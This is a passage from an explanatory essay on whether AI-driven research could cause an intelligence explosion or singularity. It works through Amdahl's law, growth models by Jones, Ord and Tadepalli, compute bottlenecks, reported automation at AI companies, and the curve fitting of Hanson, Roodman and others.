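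The extra software also had few users. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000, but their combined use in the first three months after release was no higher than before. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the additional apps are poor or people need longer to discover them.

### How a slow step limits the gain

Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science, explains why more nodes can produce so little. Suppose that agents can divide a share p of the work among themselves, while the rest has to happen one step at a time. With n agents, the work goes faster by a factor of

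1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

With unlimited agents, the factor is 1.25 if p is 0.2, 2 if p is 0.5 and 10 if p is 0.9, as in the earlier example of the 100-day project. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) tested teams of three recent models on programming and data tasks with these three values of p. Teams generally gained most on the tasks they could divide, as the law predicts, but the results also depended on the model.

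Demirer and colleagues use a more flexible model, in which each stage of software production combines the output of the stage before with human effort. If output at one stage rises by a factor of G and human effort at the next stays the same, output at the next stage rises by a factor of

(θG^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ)

Here θ is the weight on the earlier stage's output, and ρ depends on how easily that output can replace human effort. They estimate from the autocomplete figures that θ is 0.75 and the elasticity of substitution is 0.25, which makes ρ −3. A low elasticity means that even a large amount of code is of little use without someone to check and assemble it.

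When G becomes infinite, G^−3 becomes zero, and the next stage gains a factor of 0.25^(−1/3), or 1.59. Unlimited code would produce only 59% more finished files. Applying the formula at all five stages between lines of code and releases gives only 9% more releases. This illustration assumes the same two values at every stage, but it shows how a few human steps can limit the effect of a very large increase in output.

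The actual rise in releases was more than three times as large. One likely reason is that newer agents also help with later stages, such as preparing pull requests. The gain is therefore limited only as long as people do the slow steps at the old speed.

### The response to more agents

The growth models usually treat λ, the response of progress to more research effort, as fixed, but under Amdahl's law it falls as the number of agents rises. The percentage gain in speed from 1% more agents is

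λ = (p/n) / ((1 − p) + p/n)

If p is 0.9, λ is 0.9 with one agent, 0.5 with nine and 0.1 with 81. Doubling a team of 81 makes the work only about 5% faster. A λ measured in small teams could therefore be far too high for large ones.

If better technology increases the number of agents but one necessary step never gets faster, λ tends towards zero and the growth exponent towards 1 − β. If ideas also get harder to find, there is then no singularity date, however fast growth was at first. But if AI speeds up the slow step along with everything else, λ need not fall towards zero. The software company automated much of its code review in less than a year, so today's slow steps are not necessarily permanent.

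None of these studies gives a usable value of λ for research. Most of the experiments hold the total computing budget fixed, so they test how best to divide effort, whereas λ describes what happens when effort increases. The software company's data come closer, because spending on its main AI coding tool rose about 20-fold per developer while pull requests rose 1.7-fold. If the relationship is a power law, its exponent is about 0.18. But this exponent is not an estimate of λ either, because the developers were already writing code before they had the tool and a pull request is not a unit of scientific progress.

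### Short tasks and long research

In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, a single agent took about seven turns to finish a task, and a scoring program then checked the result. Research projects last months or years, and large teams could do better on them. A field contains many separate questions, so thousands of agents could work on different ones and rarely need to communicate. Long projects also produce more material than one agent can keep in view, one of the conditions under which Tran and Kiela expect teams to become competitive. Kim and colleagues suggest that agents might eventually exchange their internal states directly instead of writing messages, which could greatly reduce the overhead of coordination.

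Other features of research, however, may limit the gains from adding agents. Copies of one model tend to have similar ideas and make similar mistakes, so they may duplicate each other's work more than human researchers do. Kim and colleagues reported redundancy of 0.41 to 0.50 in their teams, where 1 is complete overlap. Experiments can take weeks regardless of how many agents are available. Research also has no known answers to check results against. If agents produce plausible findings faster than anyone can verify them, verification becomes the slow step, as it did for code.

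## AI that improves AI, and the time each cycle takes

AI could restore the link between technology and research effort, which broke when families stopped having more children as they got richer. More efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, and these can start on the next improvement without the twenty years it takes to raise and educate a person. In Jones's idea production function, this makes growth hyperbolic if λ, which measures how much research output rises with research effort, is greater than β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

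*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many AI systems OpenAI could run as researchers. OpenAI's chips can produce about 10^13 tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and models use about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a person one working day. If future models matched expert researchers and needed no more computing power than today's models, OpenAI could run about 20 million of them. The estimate could be ten times too high or too low, but even 2 million would far exceed the thousands of human researchers at the leading companies.

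### Solomonoff's four years

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described this feedback loop in 1985. Human engineers had been doubling computer speeds at a steady rate, and Solomonoff considered what would happen if AI took over that work. In Ord's simple version, the first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months and so on, because the AI researchers run twice as fast after each doubling. As in Hutter's simulated society, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, here four years.

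Solomonoff's own equations also include money. Let C be the effective size of the computer science community, counting both people and AI and starting at 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also starting at 1, and R the rate of spending on AI. Then

dC/dt = Rx

and x grows at a percentage rate proportional to C. If the original community could double x every four years, combining the two equations gives

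dC/dt = R + 0.087(C² − 1)

The squared term is the same one as in the population models. Sandberg calculates that if spending starts at a rate that would double the community in a year, the singularity comes after about four and a half years. With a tenth of that money it comes after about 11 years, and with a hundredth after about 21. Cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long, because falling prices soon make up for much of the missing money.

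The roboticist Hans Moravec wanted to know how much of this depended on exponential progress. In his first model, knowledge X gives computers a speed of e^X. If people add knowledge at a constant rate, computing speed grows exponentially, but if computers do the research, dX/dt = e^X and there is a singularity. Moravec considered a speed of e^X far too optimistic, but found that knowledge could increase speed much less than this and still lead to a singularity.

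Suppose the first generation of machines takes two years to design its successor, and generation n works n² times as fast as the first. The design times are then 2 years, 6 months, 2.7 months and so on, and they add up to 3.3 years. If generation n is only n times as fast, the design times are 2 years, 1 year, 8 months, 6 months and so on, and their sum grows without limit. A million generations would take about 29 years, but the number completed by any given date would always be finite. For the total time to be finite, speed would have to grow only slightly faster than n.

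Ord notes that faster chips have required more and more researchers and capital, that manufacturing them takes time, and that physics limits their speed. For these reasons, most recent models concern software, which a company can use almost as soon as it is ready.

### The growth exponent for AI research

Li and colleagues illustrate their model with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. They took these values from Chan and colleagues, who had averaged estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. Those estimates come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, the growth exponent is

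1 − 1.01 + 1.40 = 1.39

and the time left until the singularity date is 1/(0.39g), where g is the present growth rate. At 15.4% a month, which corresponds to the 4.5-month doubling time used earlier, that is about 17 months. At 5% a month it is 51 months.

Chan and colleagues focus more on when progress would become ten times as fast, so that a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months and that each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. Progress would then be ten times as fast after about 17 months. The singularity would follow two months later, but they expect the model to break down before then.

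These dates are also calculated as if progress were smooth. Li and colleagues let improvements arrive at random and find that the range of likely dates is wider when each improvement is larger. If each one raises capability by 1%, the singularity is 15.5 to 17.9 months away in 90% of cases. If each one doubles capability, that range is 9.7 to 31.9 months.

All three papers use r for the ratio λ/β, not for the growth exponent. Both are above 1 when λ is greater than β, so either can be used to tell whether there is a singularity. With these estimates they are almost equal, at 1.386 and 1.39, but only because β is close to 1. If λ and β were both half as large, the ratio would still be 1.386, but the growth exponent would fall to about 1.2 and the 17 months would become 33.

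### How λ came out above 1

Taken literally, a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. This is surprising, because λ should be below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The high value is probably due to the data.

Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by the number of papers published in each field, and assumed that software had improved at a constant rate. But the computing power available for research grew rapidly during the same years. If it caused some of the progress, a model that counts only papers attributes that progress to them, and its estimate of λ is too high. As with Jones's data, assuming constant progress also means that the data determine the ratio of λ to β but only weakly constrain either one alone. The 1.40 is therefore poor evidence that larger groups of researchers are more productive per person.

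The ratio is uncertain too. The central estimates for the three fields range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, with its lower end just above the threshold of 1, but the intervals for the other two fields extend down to 0.73 and 0.38. Counting papers also misses ideas from neighbouring fields, such as the "residual connections" used in language models, which owe much to computer vision. This could bias the estimated ratio in either direction, depending on whether research in the neighbouring fields grew faster or more slowly.

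Ho and Whitfill also measured effort by OpenAI's staff and computing power after 2022. Spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of training language models roughly tripled. If computing power is given a weight of two-thirds, its approximate share of the research budget, λ/β is about 0.96. Their estimate of the ratio therefore falls above or below the threshold depending on how they measure effort.

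### Efficiency and capability

All these estimates treat better AI as equivalent to a larger amount of AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students could outperform Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His model divides AI research into many tasks. AI can improve in capability, which is the share of tasks it can do at all, and in efficiency, which is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power.

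Efficiency and capability can't replace each other. Improving only efficiency leaves people as the bottleneck on the tasks AI can't do, while improving only capability spreads a fixed amount of computing power across more tasks. The table shows how much unlimited AI labour could speed up research at most in this model, using Tadepalli's figure of 0.61 for how easily one task can substitute for another. The last column gives the limit under Amdahl's law.

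| Share of tasks AI can do | Maximum speed-up in Tadepalli's model | Under Amdahl's law |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 2.2 | 1.35 |
| 50% | 5.9 | 2 |
| 90% | 370 | 10 |
| 99% | 130,000 | 100 |

The limits are higher in his model because people move from automated tasks to the remaining ones, and because doing more of one task can partly make up for doing less of another.

Suppose that a 1% rise in technology makes AI η% more efficient and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ%. With σ for the substitution figure, there is a singularity only if both

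λη/β > 1 and λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1

The left-hand sides are the returns to efficiency and to capability. If technology is measured by efficiency, η is 1 and the return to efficiency is the familiar λ/β. AI never takes over every task in this model, but a singularity is still possible if the share of tasks left to people shrinks fast enough.

Tadepalli estimates the return to efficiency at 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. He measures capability using the time horizon from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. With this measure, he estimates the return at 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. When he draws the uncertain inputs at random, 49% of the draws produce an explosion.

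The 49% result is close to even odds mostly because nobody knows how fast efficiency is improving. Published estimates differ by a factor of ten. None of the draws in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress produce an explosion, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth. Better data could move the 49% a long way in either direction. The model also assumes that the exponents stay constant indefinitely, and it includes the computing power that runs AI researchers but not what their experiments need.

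In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model AI as one sector in a network of innovation, where progress in one sector can speed up another. Chan and colleagues report that, in this model, sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could produce an explosion even if some tasks are hard to automate. The exponent of 1.39 applies to a different case, in which AI already does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Letting AI help supply better hardware, as this model does, makes an explosion possible in more cases but adds the delays of building chips.

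### Computing power for experiments

AIs that do research need computing power both to think and to test their ideas. If a company has a thousand times as many researchers but the same number of chips, each researcher gets a thousandth as much computing power for experiments.

Ho and Whitfill consider a case in which research effort depends on compute raised to the power 2/3 and labour raised to the power 1/3. Doubling AI labour alone then raises effort by only 26%. Every estimate of the effective ratio falls to a third of its previous value, which puts them all below 1. With λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the growth exponent falls from 1.39 to about 0.46, so progress slows in percentage terms.

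In a stronger version of the objection, labour and computing power are even poorer substitutes for each other. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* works through a standard economic formula in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress only about 30 times as fast, which would be an enormous speed-up but not a singularity.

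However, the ratio of researchers to computing power has changed by orders of magnitude, and neither has become a hard limit so far. This is some evidence that the two can replace each other more easily than the harsher formula assumes. AI researchers might also choose better experiments, run them with less computing power or learn more from small ones. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers already extrapolate from very small training runs to larger ones.

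The reply fails if researchers can't trust an idea until it works on the largest models. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from four AI laboratories to study how well research labour can replace computing power. Chan and colleagues interpret the evidence to mean that a software explosion is impossible if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient software doesn't solve this, because it reduces the computing power an experiment needs by the same factor as it makes the largest runs more powerful.

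Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that a few innovations that help mainly in large training runs may account for much of the measured gain in efficiency. For example, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, helps much more in large runs than in small ones. Epoch AI adds that some earlier analyses underestimated software progress, and that correcting this makes an intelligence explosion seem more likely.

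The historical trends are also consistent with a model that rules out a software explosion. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that spending on computing power drives progress in algorithms. Time horizons and computing power both grew at constant rates between 2019 and 2025, which fits this assumption. But they could have grown together for other reasons, so past growth alone cannot show what AI researchers would achieve if the supply of chips stopped growing.

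### Improvement in steps

Some experiments are slow however many chips a company has. The largest training runs can take three months or more, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Ho and Whitfill remark that even infinitely many researchers as good as Alec Radford could not make infinite progress in five minutes. The growth equations leave out these delays, because in them every improvement immediately helps to produce the next one.

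Ord replaces the continuous equation with separate cycles. In cycle number n, an AI system of capability A helps to produce its successor, which takes a time T_n (the generation time) and adds a gain of ΔA_n. He proves that there is a singularity if and only if

T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite

and

ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … is infinite

For AI that improves AI to reach a singularity, infinitely many cycles of improvement must fit into a finite time, and their gains must add up without limit. If either condition fails, no amount of success on the other can make up for it.

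Suppose every cycle takes the same time, A starts at 1, and each cycle adds A² to A. Under the continuous equation dA/dt = A², A would reach infinity after one unit of time. With discrete cycles, A becomes 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. This growth is double exponential, but A is still finite after any number of cycles.

Shrinking generation times can produce a singularity only if they shrink fast enough. The next table compares cycles that take 1/n years with cycles that take 1/2^n years.

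| Cycles completed | Years elapsed if cycle n takes 1/n years | Years elapsed if it takes 1/2^n years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.875 |
| 10 | 2.9 | 0.999 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | just under 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.4 | just under 1 |

Only the schedule in the last column produces a singularity, and it does so even if each cycle adds the same small amount to A.

Ord gives two examples to show how sharp the boundary is. In the first, cycle n takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A, which is far faster than any growth rate discussed so far, but there is no singularity. In the second, cycle n takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A, yet a singularity arrives after about 101 years. The two schedules would be hard to tell apart for a very long time, since a million cycles take 14.4 years on the first and 13.5 on the second.

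The singularity therefore matters less here than it seems, because the system without one is far more explosive in practice. Li and colleagues find much the same with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. If each improvement takes three months to reach the AI workforce, there is no singularity, but the logarithm of A eventually doubles every 6.4 months. After a system a thousand times as capable as the first, one a million times as capable would follow 6.4 months later, and one a trillion times as capable 6.4 months after that.

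### The course Ord expects

Ord doubts that generation times can get close to zero. A new method for making chips can take decades to develop, and a better way to train models can take months. An AI system can rewrite its own scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, in seconds. But rewriting the scaffold repeatedly without changing the model would probably soon stop helping.

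If there is a shortest possible cycle, and if each cycle improves A by a roughly constant percentage, Ord expects progress to pass through four phases. It starts out exponential, at the speed of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, the cycles get shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the cycles can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again, but at machine speed. Finally, A approaches a ceiling and levels off.

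Suppose each cycle doubles A, the first takes 12 months and each later cycle is 10% shorter. Without a minimum cycle time, the singularity would come after ten years. If no cycle can take less than a month, A follows the same path for more than nine years, doubling 24 times and growing about 17-million-fold. After that, it doubles once a month. A minimum cycle time can therefore rule out a singularity but still allow an intelligence explosion in the ordinary sense of the term.

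The ceiling could be well below the limits of intelligence. Ord mentions the limits of silicon chips, neural networks and available training data, and the possibility that the first system isn't good enough to get far. The sequence of phases also depends on his assumption that each cycle brings a constant percentage gain. If each cycle added only a fixed amount, growth would be linear, not exponential, once generation time reached its minimum.

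Ord's theorem is the firmest result in this debate, because it holds for any feedback that works in steps. The course he predicts is more speculative. Nobody knows how short the cycles could become, and the shortest possible cycle affects the outcome as much as λ and β do. He suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

### What AI companies have measured

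AI already does a large part of the work at the companies that develop it. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Anthropic also publishes an index of how much research and development its model Claude completes with only high-level human supervision. The index rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, although Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

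AI could lead a quarter of the research without making it twice as fast. If AI could do 26% of research tasks and did them instantly, research would go 1.35 times as fast under Amdahl's law and at most 2.2 times as fast in Tadepalli's model. These limits are rough, because the index measures how a company divides its present work, which may include many tasks that nobody would have bothered with before.

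OpenAI's figures have a similar weakness. By mid-August 2026, according to Li and colleagues, its research organisation was using 3.1 working days of agent time for every human working day. This measures how long agents ran, not how much they discovered. The company also had more computing power than before, and people still had to direct the work. In October 2026 it released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model and withdrew three the next day because of a sign error. So even in mathematics, where computers can check many of the proofs, the number of new results can exceed the number that other researchers can rely on.

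*The economics of recursive self-improvement* (Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) defines self-sustaining acceleration as AI speeding up its own progress without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. Chan and colleagues, citing its analysis, judge that the gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion, but that newer systems are probably approaching it. The threshold depends on the returns to research, which are uncertain.

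Faster progress at these companies would not alone show that they had crossed the threshold, because their staff and computing power are growing too. Ho and Whitfill propose experiments that could separate the causes, such as giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they improve the software. They also suggest testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones, though only a few companies could afford that test at full scale.

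## Telling a hyperbola from other curves

If AI research had begun to speed itself up, the acceleration should eventually be visible in the data. Recognising it early is hard because hyperbolic, exponential and S-shaped curves look similar until late. Economic historians have a similar problem, and have fitted very different curves to nearly the same figures.

### Three curves through the same data

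The second column below gives invented measurements of a quantity, taken every five years for twenty years. The other columns show the exponential 100e^(0.02t), the hyperbola 101/(1 − t/60) and the logistic curve 300/(1 + 2.03e^(−0.0337t)), which levels off at 300.

| Year | Data | Exponential | Hyperbola | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 101 | 99 |
| 5 | 111 | 111 | 110 | 110 |
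| 10 | 121 | 122 | 121 | 122 |
| 15 | 135 | 135 | 135 | 135 |
| 20 | 149 | 149 | 152 | 147 |
| 30 | – | 182 | 202 | 173 |
| 40 | – | 223 | 303 | 196 |
| 60 | – | 332 | infinite | 236 |

All three curves stay within about 2% of the data. If the measurements have errors of that size, no statistical test on the first twenty years can reliably distinguish them.

The growth rates differ sooner than the totals do. In year 20 the logistic curve grows by 1.7% a year, the exponential by 2% and the hyperbola by 2.5%. But if one measurement is 2% too low and the next, five years later, is 2% too high, the growth rate calculated from them is about 0.8 percentage points too high, an error as large as the gap between the logistic curve and the hyperbola. A longer record helps only if the old measurements are about as accurate as the new ones, and in economic history they are far less accurate.

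### Hanson's growth phases

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) describes world output as a few long periods of steady exponential growth, each much faster than the one before. Hanson used 54 estimates covering two million years. Most came from the economic historian Brad De Long, who had combined population figures with estimates of income per person. Hanson replaced De Long's figures for years before 10,000 BCE.

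His simplest model adds up four exponentials. Its average error is 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004. But one of the four, with a doubling time of 58 years, matches no obvious period of history and seems to be there only to smooth the change from farming to industry. Hanson prefers a model with three phases, in which an old economy of size x and a new one of size y combine to give a total of

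(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

The new phase takes over almost instantly when the constant a is large, and very gradually when a is close to zero. Hanson's fit gives a value of 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming, two activities that competed for the same land and workers. It gives 0.094 for the change from farming to industry, both of which benefited from the other.

| Phase | Doubling time | Start of dominance |
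|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BCE |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

This model's average error is 1.7%. Both models have eight adjustable constants and a simple hyperbola has at most three, so they would be expected to fit better. Hanson therefore also fitted his models to the data up to 1900 and compared their forecasts with what followed. By his figures, world output grew 37-fold in the twentieth century. The four-exponential model predicted 35-fold growth, while the model he prefers predicted only 22-fold.

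That model has also done badly since. In 2020, when its equation has industry taking over, growth should be about 5.5% a year, halfway between the rates for farming and industry. Output would then double in about 12.5 years. World output actually took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019, growing about 3.7% a year. De Long's series includes an allowance for better and more varied goods, which adds about 0.7 points a year, less than half of the gap.

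Hanson forecasts the next phase by assuming that growth will speed up by about the same factor as in earlier transitions. Farming doubled output 246 times as fast as hunting, and industry 144 times as fast as farming. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by these ratios gives 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. He gets a third estimate, 2.1 weeks, from the growth of animal brains, which doubled in size every 34 million years before humans appeared.

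These figures depend heavily on the model. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998) put the next doubling time between one month and four years, while the December 2000 version of the longer paper (Hanson, 2000) suggests days. The dates are even less certain. If each phase multiplied world output by a similar amount, the next one should have started in 1976 or 1996, before Hanson made the forecast. Other ways of comparing the phases give dates between 2067 and 2120. The estimates rest on only two past transitions and an analogy with brains.

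### Roodman's hyperbola with random shocks

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, treats history as one accelerating process that accidents can speed up or hold back. An epidemic might delay an invention by centuries, for example. With Y for world output, his model is roughly

growth rate of Y = sY^B + δ + random shock

where s and δ are constants. Without the shocks and δ, this is the hyperbolic equation with a growth exponent r of 1 + B. The shocks turn the single singularity date into a range of dates, which Roodman explores by simulating thousands of alternative histories.

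His main series has 36 estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. He uses only one figure per decade after 1950, because short booms and recessions could otherwise distort the long-run pattern.

| Data | Growth exponent r | Median singularity date |
|---|---|---|
| World output since 10,000 BCE (preferred) | 1.55 | 2047 |
| World output since 1 million BCE | 1.63 | 2041 |
| The same, with annual figures after 1950 | 1.52 | 2060 |
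| World population since 10,000 BCE | about 1.5 | 2175 |

The standard error of the 2047 date is eight years. In the preferred model, the chance that world output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10^69. That figure assumes the equation holds forever, so it is almost useless for estimating the chance that growth will really explode.

The model follows history fairly well. When Roodman runs simulations forward from 10,000 BCE, actual output mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the results. But when he predicts each observation from the one before, the errors form a pattern. Growth was faster than predicted in the nineteenth century, and since 1960 it has fallen further and further behind. The pattern is stronger when he also fits the model only to data from before each observation.

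Recent growth has been well below the hyperbola's path. Ignoring the shocks, a hyperbola with exponent r = 1.55 that is 28 years from its singularity in 2019 grows by about 6.5% a year at that point, but actual growth over the previous two decades was about 3.7%. With the same exponent and the actual growth rate as the starting point, the singularity moves to the late 2060s, and even that date assumes growth starts accelerating again immediately.

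Other versions fail more obviously. When Roodman fits the model to output per person, the typical simulated history reaches infinity by 6600 BCE, because a curve steep enough for the last few centuries is much too steep for the millennia before. With the million-year series, about 98% of simulated histories that start from the beginning never take off. Roodman says this could mean civilisation was a lucky accident, or that the model leaves out too much. The second explanation is more likely, since he uses the same constants before and after the evolution of language.

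He replies to critics of the infinite forecast that steady growth needs explaining too. Standard economic models produce steady growth only because economists assume that population or technology grows at a constant rate. If everything in the economy depends on everything else, growth normally speeds up or collapses. This is a good reason not to treat the last two centuries as an economy's natural state, but it doesn't show that they are a temporary interruption.

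### The quality of the ancient figures

Choosing between phases and a hyperbola requires knowing how growth rates changed in the distant past, where the figures are least reliable. Roodman cites error ranges for population of ±5% in 1900, ±25% in 1700, ±75% in the year 1 and ±100% in 10,000 BCE. If the best estimate were that population grew 3.5-fold between the years 1 and 1700, the average growth rate would be 0.07% a year. But if both population figures could be off by their full margins, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.02% to 0.17%.

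The data leave a sevenfold range of growth rates, which is too wide to distinguish Hanson's phases from Roodman's hyperbola. In 3000 BCE, Hanson's farming economy grows by about 0.08% a year, and a hyperbola with Roodman's preferred exponent and date grows by 0.04%. In the year 1000, the figures are 0.08% and 0.17%, so the two differ by about a factor of two at both dates.

The figures for the hunting phase are weaker still. One of Hanson's few data points is an estimate of half a million people about 750,000 years ago. The estimate was calculated by multiplying an inhabited area by a population density, and Roodman noticed that the product should have been 9.65 million. The world had about four million people in 10,000 BCE, so with the corrected figure the population would have more than halved during a phase of supposedly steady growth. Roodman instead uses older estimates, which Hanson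 had rejected as forty-year-old speculation.

Income estimates add further assumptions. Roodman sets income per person at $400 a year for all dates up to 10,000 BCE, so his earliest output figures are just population figures multiplied by a constant. De Long infers income from the population growth rate, which makes income per person rise substantially between the years 1 and 1000, whereas the standard estimates show a slight fall. Different authors' population figures rarely differ by more than 30%, but this is weak evidence that they are accurate, because authors often copied or adjusted one another's numbers.

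Roodman handled the uncertainty by giving the oldest observations about a third of the weight of modern ones. He also repeated the fit after raising all the figures by amounts that reflect their uncertainty, and again after lowering them. The median date moved only to 2043 and 2050, so it changes little if the ancient figures are all too high or all too low. This doesn't test for errors that change direction from one century to the next, which could make smooth growth look like separate phases or hide real ones. Recent output also largely determines the date, so the date can be robust even when the shape of the curve is not.

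Economists also disagree about the shape of recent growth. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, argues that productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) rises by fixed amounts rather than fixed percentages. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, growth is 2% at first but only 1% once productivity reaches 200. Over the longer past, Philippon finds a series of straight lines that became steeper around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, report strong evidence for additive growth across countries and periods, and find that professional forecasts fit it too. (This is Callum Jones, not the Jones of the idea production function.) Productivity is only one part of output, so it could grow additively even if total output grew exponentially. But if researchers can't agree on whether modern productivity grows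 exponentially, they have little hope of identifying the curve for the Stone Age.

### What each account predicts

| Account | Growth until the next acceleration | Next acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Settles at the rate of the industrial phase | A jump, probably within a century, to a doubling time of weeks or days |
| Roodman's model | Keeps rising | Continuous, with a median singularity date of 2047 |
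| Philippon | Falls in percentage terms | A rare switch to larger yearly gains |
| Conventional forecast | Falls to 2.5% a year or less | None |

Hanson and Roodman disagree more about the next few decades than about what follows. Roodman points out that Hanson's phases would also produce a singularity if they continued without end. If the industrial phase lasts nine doublings, or 57 years, and each later phase also lasts nine doublings but is 150 times as fast as the one before, all the later phases together would take less than five months. Hanson doesn't predict this because he thinks growth would probably reach physical limits within a few decades of the next transition.

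Roodman doesn't take his singularity date of 2047 literally either. He expects some factor missing from the model to matter before then, and suggests AI as the most plausible cause of a great acceleration. Depleting natural resources might have the opposite effect. In one of his simulations, economic activity uses them up, and output rises towards the explosion but then falls to zero. He concludes that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, a modest claim that the evidence supports much better than it supports the 2047 date.

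### A forecast that AI progress peaked around 2024

AI has a much shorter history than the world economy but much better records. Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, model it as a series of S-curves, one for each wave of technology:

L(t) = a₀ + the sum of aᵢ / (1 + e^(−(t − mᵢ)/wᵢ))

Here aᵢ is how much wave i eventually adds, mᵢ is the year when it grows fastest, and wᵢ sets how long it lasts. They fitted this to the cumulative number of well-known AI systems between 1950 and 2023, and checked the result against AI research papers, transistors on graphics chips and the number of Internet users. They conclude that the present deep-learning wave grew fastest around 2024 and will fade around 2035–2040 unless there is a fundamental innovation. They therefore consider a singularity unlikely in the foreseeable future.

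The last conclusion follows from the choice of equation, since a finite sum of S-curves always levels off. The date of the peak is also doubtful. It falls a year after the data end in 2023, much as the logistic curve's midpoint in the invented example falls in year 21, just after those data end. A logistic curve fitted to growth that has not begun to slow can easily place its midpoint just past the end of the data.

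Growth in measured AI capability has not slowed since 2024. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI systems into one score, put the best model at 142.3 in December 2024 and at 150 in August 2025. Epoch AI's September 2026 page on OpenAI's newest flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, lists a score of 167. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI finds that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before.

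But this doesn't refute the forecast of Jin and his colleagues, because they counted systems and papers, and the number of papers could rise or fall regardless of how capable the systems become. Two years is also too short for a fair test. If the wave ends in about 2037, the middle of their range, their curve should be rising only about 7% more slowly in 2026 than at its fastest. The condition about fundamental innovation makes the forecast even harder to refute, since they could attribute any later progress to such an innovation.

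### Two measures of the same progress

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model succeeds at half the time, seems to show much faster progress than the index. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The doubling time shrinks, as it would on a hyperbola, from about 196 days when measured since 2019 to 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

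A single change of pace would also make the average doubling time shorter for later starting dates. For example, the horizon could have doubled every seven months until 2024 and every three or four months afterwards, with exponential growth in both periods. Later estimates of about four months, from the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, suggest that the doubling time has not kept shrinking. METR also corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered recent values by up to 20%. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The best models have reached that limit, so the series can no longer show whether progress is accelerating.

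The index has risen in nearly a straight line since 2024, by about 14 to 15 points a year, which is consistent with exponential growth in the horizon. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the index rose from 125.8 to 150 while the horizon doubled about six times, or once for every four points. At that rate, 15 points a year would mean the horizon doubles about every 100 days, which is close to METR's own figures.

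Ord finds the same ambiguity in chess. Players' strength is usually given as an Elo rating, and chess programs have gained Elo points at a roughly constant rate. But Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure, which gives the odds that one player beats another. On that measure, the programs have improved exponentially. Neither scale is clearly the right one, so a claim that AI is improving "exponentially" should specify the scale.

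A singularity date depends less on the scale. If a quantity becomes infinite on a certain date, its logarithm does too, though it rises much less steeply before then. The straight line in the index is therefore still evidence about a singularity date. If the index follows the logarithm of the time horizon, and the horizon is on a hyperbola that ends in 2030, the index should have been rising 60% faster in September 2026 than two years earlier. Epoch AI's estimates of its pace show no such increase. With a singularity date in 2050, the increase would have been only about 9%, too small to notice. The index is therefore evidence against a hyperbola that ends very soon, but not against one that ends in a few decades or against a new acceleration that hasn't started yet.

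### When a measure becomes infinite

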